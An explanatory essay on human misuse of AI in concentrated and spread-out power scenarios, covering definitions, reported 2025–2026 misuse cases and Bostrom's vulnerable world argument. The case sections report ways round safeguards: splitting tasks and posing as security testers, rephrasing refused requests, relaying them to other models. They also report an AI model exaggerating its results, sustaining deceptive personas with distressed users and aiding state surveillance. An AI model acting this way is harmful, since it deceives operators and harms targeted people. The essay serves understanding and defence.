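# Human misuse of advanced AI when power is concentrated and when it is spread

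## What counts as misuse, and what do "unipolar" and "multipolar" mean?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of AI systems by people to cause serious harm or to take power illegitimately. A fraudster with an ordinary subscription can misuse AI, and so can the executives of the company that built the system or the officials of a government that runs it. Which of them poses the greatest danger depends on how far the technology has spread. In a unipolar world, one actor controls AI far more capable than anyone else's, and the worry is how that actor will use it. In a multipolar world, several or many independent actors control AI of comparable capability, so none can simply dictate to the rest, but any of them might do damage.

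Writers on AI risk tend to use "misuse" for two different situations, which Shlegeris separates in *Two different meanings of "misuse"*. In the first, weak actors gain the means to do harm that was previously beyond them, such as designing a biological weapon. In the second, people who are already powerful use AI to strengthen their hold on power, in the worst case to the point of totalitarianism. Shlegeris objects to using one word for both because people propose technical fixes that work only against weak actors, while describing the danger in terms that suggest the fixes also cover the powerful. The web page *What is an AI singleton?*, a companion to Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024), calls the first "bottom-up misuse" by members of the public, which becomes more likely as access widens, and the second "top-down misuse" by officials and elites,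 which becomes more likely as control tightens.

### Whose intent matters

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses a narrower definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, "against the intent of the developer". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here a system that can match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.) Using a system includes modifying it, so the definition covers someone who retrains a model to remove its refusals as well as someone who types in a harmful request.

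They separate misuse from three other sources of harm, mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing it. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, where no change to a single person's behaviour or a single system would have prevented the harm. One example is an arms race that every participant would rather avoid.

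An accident can do as much harm as an attack, but it isn't misuse, because nobody intended the harm. For example, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis in hospital patients but missed two thirds of the cases. One input in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which a hospital doesn't yet know when a prediction would help.

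Suppose a chief executive orders his staff to turn the company's best model against an elected government. For practical purposes he is the developer, so he is not acting against the developer's intent, and the definition of misuse does not cover him. The same is true of a ministry that trains its own model to track dissidents. Neither case is misalignment, because the AI does as it is told. Neither is a mistake, and neither is structural, because the harm would not have happened if one person had chosen differently. Both cases therefore fall outside all four categories. Shah and colleagues say their categories are not exhaustive, but this is the central case when power is concentrated, and a definition that excludes it is of limited use.

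The omission has a practical reason, because Shah and colleagues group risks by the countermeasures that address them and write from the position of a developer whose adversary is an outsider. Most of their countermeasures are ones a developer applies to its users: training a model to refuse, monitoring accounts, and restricting who gets access. A developer can switch all of these off for itself. A partial exception is their proposal to limit how many people can access a model's inner workings on their own, which would also constrain insiders. They also note that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help, which applies to a head of government at least as well as to a hacker.

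An older definition avoids the problem by leaving out the developer's wishes. Brundage and colleagues (2018), quoted by Shah and colleagues, counted as malicious any case where an individual or organisation deploys AI to undermine the security of another. But leaving out the developer's wishes makes misuse harder to identify, because a developer can write its intent into a usage policy that anyone can check behaviour against, whereas "serious harm" and "illegitimate" call for judgement. Gaining power is clearly not enough to count as misuse. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist, and a company that outsells its rivals has more of it without having misused anything. People will disagree about police surveillance under a valid but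 harsh law, but they will disagree much less about an attack that kills thousands, or about an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes the state with AI in place of human supporters.

### The assumption that the AI obeys

Comparing misuse in unipolar and multipolar worlds requires assuming that an AI system does roughly what its human controller wants, so that the harm comes from the human's purpose. The controller may not be the person using the system. For example, a model that refuses a customer's request for help with a poison is doing what the company trained it to do.

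The assumption is needed to keep two problems separate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), distinguishes a "control problem", whether people can keep advanced AI under control at all, from a "political problem", which includes the chance that a small group monopolises the benefits. Arguments about one do not automatically apply to the other. For instance, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour a world with many superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) over a world with one. Suppose each new system has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. With a single superintelligence, there is a ninety per cent chance that humanity's only ruler is hostile or indifferent, whereas with a large population of them, about a tenth will be on humanity's side. This argument is about the values of machines.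 If the machines are obedient and the doubt concerns their owners, it is a separate question whether a well-meaning minority of owners, or even a majority, could protect everyone else. The answer depends on what weapons the other owners have.

Richard Ngo (2024) thinks the distinction between misuse and misalignment is a poor one. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, he argues that as AI systems act more independently, misusing one comes to mean telling it to act on its own, which blurs the two. He would rather speak of "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AI systems that pursue power illegitimately together. He is probably right about agents that work for weeks towards a loosely stated goal. But even then, a person chose the goal and had the access needed to start the agent, and we can ask who should have that access without first settling how faithfully the agent follows its orders.

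### Weights, safeguards and the balance of attack and defence

Who counts as the controller depends largely on who has the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Once they are released, the maker can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that releasing weights is harder to reverse than selling access because it removes many of the ways to intervene later.

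Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, are among those means. They include trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. They work only while the developer keeps the weights private. Shah and colleagues note that a modest amount of further training can often remove them. It is therefore useful to distinguish a customer, who uses a model under limits, from a holder, who has unrestricted use of the most capable AI. Someone who downloads an open-weight model escapes the limits, but becomes a holder only if that model is about as good as the best closed ones. The case against wide access therefore depends a good deal on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

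Two more terms concern how much damage access can do. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. A chatbot that repeats a library book gives little uplift to someone who can get the book. A technology is offence-dominant when attacking with it is cheaper or easier than defending. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software. The defence works only if both find the same flaw, which is unlikely. With enough investment, the defender may find and repair nearly all the flaws, and the advantage can then pass to the defence.

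So the label describes a particular situation rather than AI in general. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the same pattern-recognition methods can detect intrusions or help an intruder evade detection, depending on who develops and deploys them and under what conditions. Biology looks worse than most fields. Shah and colleagues judge that biological research is strongly offence-dominant, and that contagion and relatively low barriers to entry add to the danger.

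### From one holder to many

The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations. According to the EA Forum (2021) entry on polarity, scholars in that field call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar if it has one, two or more than two centres of power, though some authors use "multipolar" for any world that is not unipolar. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term in this broader sense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences as the poles, but for misuse by people, the relevant poles are the humans who hold power.

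*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a related idea, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a universal, self-enforcing moral code, and it could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. The risk is that nothing outside a bad singleton would correct it, whereas a badly run state today may lose people to emigration or fall behind its competitors, and its citizens can see that others live better.

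A unipolar world need not be a singleton, because one actor may have by far the best AI and still be unable or unwilling to rule everyone else. *Superintelligence* uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. It is hard to say when anyone has had one. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on the book, one participant suggests that the United States may have had one when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its industry to the German invasion, and would hardly have collapsed after losing a few cities.

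Unipolar and multipolar are therefore best understood as the ends of a scale, and the number of holders is only part of what fixes a position on it. Ten companies with one of them years ahead are closer to the unipolar end than three companies that are level. How much a lead is worth depends in turn on how quickly it can be used. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of this. Let *L* be the time by which the follower lags behind the leader, *A* the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower the follower, and *D* the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. The leader is ready at time *A* and the follower is safe at time *L + D*, so the leader wins if

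*A < L + D*.

If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins however short the lag. In one illustration, the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence 3, and a unipolar outcome is nearly certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability of that outcome falls to about 0.3 per cent. The model was written for AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the inequality is the same if a human orders the attack. The model assumes that a decisive attack exists and that the leader will attempt it. It is far from obvious that such an attack exists against a nuclear-armed state.

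### What exactly is concentrated?

Take a country with a single AI company and a hundred million customers. Is AI concentrated there? It depends on whether one is asking about development (who builds the models), provision (who runs them and offers the service) or control over use (who decides what they do from day to day). The three can vary separately, and the company's own choices change the picture:

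| What the company does | Development | Provision | Control over use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access to the public | One company | One company | A hundred million customers, within the company's limits |
| Publishes the weights | One company | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone with enough hardware, without enforceable limits |
| Serves only the government | One company | One company | The government |
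| Sells access, while its head keeps an unrestricted version | One company | One company | Customers within limits, the head without them |

In the ordinary case, where the company sells access to the public, development is as concentrated as it could be and use is widely spread, so there are grounds to worry about both monopoly and criminals. From the outside, this country would also look just like the one in the last row, which has a hundred million customers and one holder. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse covers a customer there who uses the model for fraud, but not the head of the company using it to overthrow the government.

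Whether power counts as unipolar or multipolar also depends on whether one looks at people within a company, companies within a country, or states. If two neighbouring countries each have one equally good AI company, there are two poles between states but a single developer within each country. A state far ahead of all others may contain several rival companies, and a company may need the consent of many employees or of only one. These internal divisions can be a real check on power. In the exchange about the atomic bomb, Grace remarked that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group involved in the project would have found it hard to do so by itself. Much of the dispute about concentrated power is over whether AI would remove that difficulty by doing the work for which a small group once needed other people.

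The world of 2026 lies between the unipolar and multipolar extremes. Several companies compete at the frontier of AI development, and a very large number of people use their models, mostly under limits the companies set. Control of the hardware is far more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

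## Who has misused AI so far, and what did it gain them?

Most public evidence of misuse comes from the companies that sell access to AI models, because they can see what their customers ask for. The fullest account is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026 by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. It describes operations that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (covertly copying one model's abilities into another). The people involved used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one published case, which involved distillation, included the more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

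Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, where depth is roughly how far an attacker gets into a victim's systems and data. Its assessments are investigators' judgements, and nobody ran the same operation without AI for comparison.

### People working alone

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for a political cause, used Claude against European political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and says the attacker broke into at least 14. Claude helped write the tools, and AI agents scouted the targets and reviewed what they found. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The attacker built a search engine that combined the stolen files with older leaks and put it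 on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. For a month the whole campaign ran on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense.

The gain here was mainly in scale. One person did an amount of programming and data processing that Anthropic thinks would previously have taken a team. The people in the index were harmed whether or not that estimate is right.

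Someone in northern Bangladesh had less success rotating through 29 Claude accounts to invent news in support of the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. At almost no cost, the operator's program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, meant for livestreams aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy. Matching videos appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no sign that they reached a wider audience.

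Lone offenders with little skill had misused AI before this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) includes the case of a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

### Criminal groups

ShinyHunters is a loose collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. This kind of extortion predates the current AI models, but suspected affiliates used Claude to do it faster. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

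The affiliates often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to examine the system, write the scripts and try again when something failed. This helped them get deeper into systems as well as work faster, since an unusual or badly documented system used to offer some protection against an intruder in a hurry. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group and worked with the authorities, other companies and victims.

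Fraudsters have gained more scale from AI. A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run most of the profiles on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Those people had been promised human company and were paying to keep talking. The studio hired gig workers for tasks Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls, and mixed them in at about one worker for every three personas.

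Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments, so a filter that reads one exchange at a time has little evidence of this kind of misuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies, whose models the studio had used for pictures and for suggesting replies to the gig workers.

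Criminals also steal access to AI itself. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, considers the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers to using AI in attacks. Stealing an account avoids that cost. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges from such thefts sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that every attempt failed.

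### Firms that sell surveillance and propaganda

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a surveillance product for the Persian Gulf market. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting for it. The user fed Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and had it estimate each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, and rate its confidence in each estimate. The software then produced briefings in formal Arabic, styled as government reports. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and has no evidence that the vendor used the project's later stages on real targets.

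Other firms sell influence. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides for different audiences. Most articles attracted little visible interest. A company in Istanbul sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, with about a thousand fake accounts and voter profiles for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboards recorded millions of views, but nobody outside the company has verified those figures.

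The most consequential commercial case involved a single subscriber in Mali, probably an independent consultant, who used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the subscriber's request, the component that writes a dossier on any given phone number no longer checked for one. Claude designed and wrote software, while local models on the customer's own machines analyse the intercepted material. Anthropic's ban on the account therefore stopped further design work but left the system running.

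### State bodies

Anthropic linked three connected operations to Chinese municipal police and state security bodies engaged in "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A cyber police unit used Claude to run a system that monitored online opinion, queried a government surveillance database and wrote daily reports for superiors. A police academy student used Claude to prepare guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as close monitoring, coercive summonses and interception before they could file a petition. Claude refused at first but complied after the student rephrased the request.

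The third user, a local state security bureau, produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad. It asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and it wrote a manual on its method for colleagues. Anthropic admits that in one of the three operations Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. It banned the accounts and says it is using the cases in training and in new safeguards. A company's ban doesn't affect the bureau's powers, its files or its access to other models.

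These offices mostly gained labour. In a separate case, a Chinese intelligence desk that watched Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong once had many teams of analysts. Anthropic says that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month with AI. Claude can also supply a skill the user lacks. A probable contractor for Chinese state security who knew no Arabic used it to approach potential informants in Syria in the local dialect and to translate their replies as they came in.

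Iran's propaganda institutions used Claude more for planning. Anthropic removed three accounts it linked to three of these institutions, one of them under the culture ministry. Staff used Claude to write doctrine manuals, campaign plans and lists of targets, and to rewrite official bulletins so that they seemed to come from foreign writers or ordinary citizens. They worked in at least six languages and hoped to expand to 20. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they signed up using foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards carried some of the output.

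The reach of state propaganda depended far more on whether its operator already had an audience than on the technology used. Most material from the nine influence operations in the report drew little or no genuine engagement. It reached the most people when state media distributed it. Staff at Russian outlets used Claude as a sub-editor, and some of its text was read on air. The Bangladeshi operator had much the same technology but no broadcaster to distribute its material.

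According to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*, China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the report and objected to smears against the country, and the Russian embassy in Washington did not answer questions.

### Attacks with less human direction

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group built an attack system from Claude's coding tool and used it against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, succeeding against a small number. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. The operators got past Claude's refusals by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to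 be security testers. Claude's reports exaggerated its results and sometimes listed credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

Ten months later, Anthropic wrote that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One attacker was a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security products detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Detection usually helps defenders by forcing attackers to spend time and money replacing their tools, but AI let this group replace its tools quickly and cheaply.

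Google's reports show how quickly the human role in AI-assisted attacks shrank in 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards using AI in attacks on an industrial scale. By then, Google's analysts had seen an attacker use AI to help find a software flaw and write code to exploit it. In September, according to Help Net Security, Google had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, although one criminal had used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. In November, Google announced that it had found such a system.

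The evidence came from a server its operator had left exposed. It held a program that studied newly released security fixes for popular web applications, worked out which flaw each one repaired, then wrote an attack and launched it. Google, quoted by Help Net Security, said the program did this "without a human in the loop". The server also held data stolen from victims. Comments in Russian described the program as a pilot, and its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that this was the first case her group had identified in which AI automated every step from discovery to break-in.

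A larger campaign in August hit hundreds of organisations that used the print-management software PaperCut. Attackers used AI to test known flaws and compile lists of targets. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) reports that the mass attack began four days after the flaws became public, so organisations that take weeks to install a fix are exposed for most of that time.

None of this requires new kinds of attack. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that attackers still mostly go after known, unrepaired flaws, but with "much greater speed and scale", according to the Hindustan Times. The automated tools also leave traces that make them easier to catch, and much AI-written attack code doesn't work. After two security fixes came out in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online. Vanderlee expects greater reach to make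 up for the failures. For example, an attacker who made ten times as many attempts at half the success rate would break into five times as many systems.

"Without a human" applies to the steps of an attack. People still built the program, supplied its accounts and chose the kind of victim. In the cases Anthropic studied, they also controlled how to make money from what they stole. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so an attack's degree of autonomy is a poor guide to the damage it does.

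### Biology: five cases and one experiment

The biological cases are harder to classify. Anthropic describes five scientists or groups of scientists who used Claude for work that could help make biological weapons but could equally serve medicine. In one case, researchers sought help with a grant application for work that would make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In another, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In both cases, the researchers reached Claude covertly from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the question of intent "an incredibly nuanced situation". Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. If none of them did, these cases are not misuse, even if the research was dangerous.

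How much the AI helped varied with the model. Filters kept the bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In about an hour, a user of the much stronger Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, on the virus family that smallpox belongs to. The filters allowed this because the proposal was about weakening a virus. Anthropic interprets the five cases as evidence that state-linked institutions doing dangerous research want American models and evade controls to get them, not as evidence of an imminent biological attack.

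There is better evidence about people without training, from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together modelled the main steps in producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group. That is about four people against five, so the difference could easily be chance.

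On individual tasks the AI group did somewhat better. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI modestly hindering novices, having no effect, or more than doubling their chances. The trial makes it unlikely that those models turned beginners into competent virologists. But so few people in either group completed the whole sequence that the trial couldn't have detected a small change in the chance of doing so, and a small change would matter if a great many people had access.

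The laboratory trial with novices is also weak evidence about the models of 2026. Anthropic says that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer say this of its current models. That statement doesn't measure how much the current models help, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The existing trial's results also can't be assumed to apply to trained scientists, who already have the manual skills that novices lack and may gain most from help with design and analysis.

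### How far to trust the companies' evidence

Anthropic says that its cases aren't typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they show what is possible but not how common it is. A broader Anthropic study looked at 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of them had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. But that figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, and it leaves out people who hid their purpose well, who may matter most.

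The company also has a commercial interest in publishing the report, though that is no reason to dismiss it. It was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, as WDBO noted, and a report like this advertises both the company's vigilance and the power of its product.

 

Much of the report is embarrassing to Anthropic, including the admissions that Claude kept up the dating personas and helped a security bureau for many sessions. Outside sources also support parts of it. A 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T product much like the one Anthropic found, and a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

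Anthropic enforces its own rules, which forbid some things that aren't misuse. Its six conventional weapons cases include a Chinese proposal for defending ships against torpedoes, which many governments would consider ordinary military work if their own navy had ordered it.

Each company sees only its own platform, and users move between platforms. When Claude refused requests from the virus researchers, the service they used passed the requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the service's operator in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. Companies learn about the use of open-weight models only by accident, as when Google found that the automated attack program on the exposed server was connected to locally run models as well as commercial ones. A fall in reported misuse could therefore mean that people had stopped misusing AI, or that they had moved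 to models nobody monitors.

Attempts are also easier to count than harms. The thefts by ShinyHunters had real victims, whereas a rocket that a group in Yemen designed with Claude's help apparently failed its test. Figures from outside the AI platforms would help, but they are ambiguous. Help Net Security reports that Google counted 22 attacks on previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to the rise, but the count doesn't separate attacks that used it from those that didn't.

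Developers wrote these reports about their customers, so the reports would not reveal an executive who misused his own company's model or a government that misused a model it had trained itself. The absence of such cases is not evidence that those who control the models behave well.

Among AI companies' customers, small groups and states already misuse the same commercial models, often in the same way. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an edge in long, targeted operations, so Anthropic goes too far in concluding that intent now distinguishes the two more than sophistication does. States also have powers that no model supplies, such as the Chinese police's power to summon the ten people on their list. The hacktivist could publish the names of political opponents but could not summon them.

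## How could wide access to advanced AI lead to catastrophe?

None of the misuse that AI companies have reported so far comes near a catastrophe. The worry about a multipolar world is that this record will stop being a good guide once a great many people have AI that can help with something far worse than theft or propaganda. The best-known argument of this kind, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is about technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful, or mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one more through luck than wisdom.

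### Easy nukes

His main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the alternative history, anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

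If nuclear weapons had been easy to make from materials such as glass, Szilard could have asked his colleagues to stop publishing, but persuading them would have meant explaining why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the unemployed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. It could have tried to confiscate all the glass, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. In reality, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had one, partly because of treaties and partly because the weapons are physically hard to build.

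The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

1. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing what more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
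2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (over a billion people today) or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts more than a decade.

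Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because "at some point" sets no date and no number of harmless inventions rules out a later black ball. It doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed, since the world could leave the default condition, though Bostrom thinks this would require far stronger policing and global governance. For AI, a more tractable question is whether a particular capability would have the effect he describes if a particular number of people had it.

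### Cheap destruction and tempting first strikes

A multipolar world can be vulnerable because it has become easy for individuals to cause destruction (Bostrom's type 1) or because powerful states have strong reasons to attack (type 2a). His other two types involve little deliberate misuse. In type 2b, a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, as in a much worse version of global warming. In type 0, a technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended to release. For example, American scientists expected a nuclear test in 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one of the ingredients would behave.

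A weapon can be fairly difficult to make and still be a type-1 vulnerability if a single attack causes enough destruction. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky, low-yield nuclear device. That would make a well-resourced terrorist group much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend its year making a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

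First-strike incentives are a different problem because they can lead ordinary, cautious leaders to do something terrible. During the Cold War, both superpowers eventually had nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack, especially those on submarines, so neither could strike first without expecting devastating retaliation. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that struck first might then have escaped almost unharmed, or believed it would.

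A simple calculation shows why that matters. Say a state puts the probability that its rival is about to attack at *q*. If it waits and the rival does attack, it suffers a loss *L*. If it attacks first, it suffers a smaller loss *C* from whatever the rival has left. Leaving aside moral scruples and any gains from conquest, attacking first looks better when

*q > C / L*.

When retaliation would be nearly as bad as being attacked, *C* is close to *L*, and the state would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking first. If striking first would cut the loss to a twentieth of *L*, a chance of attack just over 5 per cent is enough. Each side knows the other can do the same calculation, which gives both more reason to be suspicious.

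Bostrom names AI as one possible source of such a situation, alongside biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and very precise manufacturing, but he doesn't say how AI would create one. AI might lower *C* by helping to find hidden submarines or disable a rival's command systems. A state might also attack a rival's AI programme because it expects that programme to produce something it could not defend against in time. Both are conjectures, though the second fits Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, in which a leader wins if it can attack before the follower has caught up and built a defence. A follower that believes the leader can do this has a reason to act early.

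An advantage from striking first is also different from attackers needing to spend less than defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes the two and uses "offence-defence balance" only for how far an attacker's spending goes compared with a defender's. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models how this narrower balance affects two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then need large arsenals to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. A large offensive advantage is less bad, since wars are frequent but tend to be short and small. This finding offers little reassurance in the case Bostrom describes, where a single war would devastate civilisation.

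The number of actors matters far less for first strikes than for technologies that make mass destruction easy. A handful of nuclear powers would be no great worry if only one in a million of those able to launch an attack would want to, but two are enough if the incentives would move almost any government. Changing attitudes, however, would help more with first strikes. Bostrom suggests that the problem would be much less alarming between countries that regard each other as Finland and Sweden do, and only a few governments would have to change. He thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would choose to cause mass destruction, might reduce type-1 risk (the risk from easy mass destruction) by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take thousands of willing people or just one.

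Restricting advanced AI to two rival governments would therefore considerably reduce the risk from lone attackers, but it would not reduce the risk of a first strike. It might even make a first strike more tempting, if each government came to see the other as the only obstacle to its own safety.

### What the number of actors does to the odds

The argument from cheap destruction can be written as a formula. Let *N* be the number of actors who have a dangerous capability, and *p* the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that one actor doesn't is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

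*1 − (1 − p)^N*.

With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the results are:

| Actors with the capability | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

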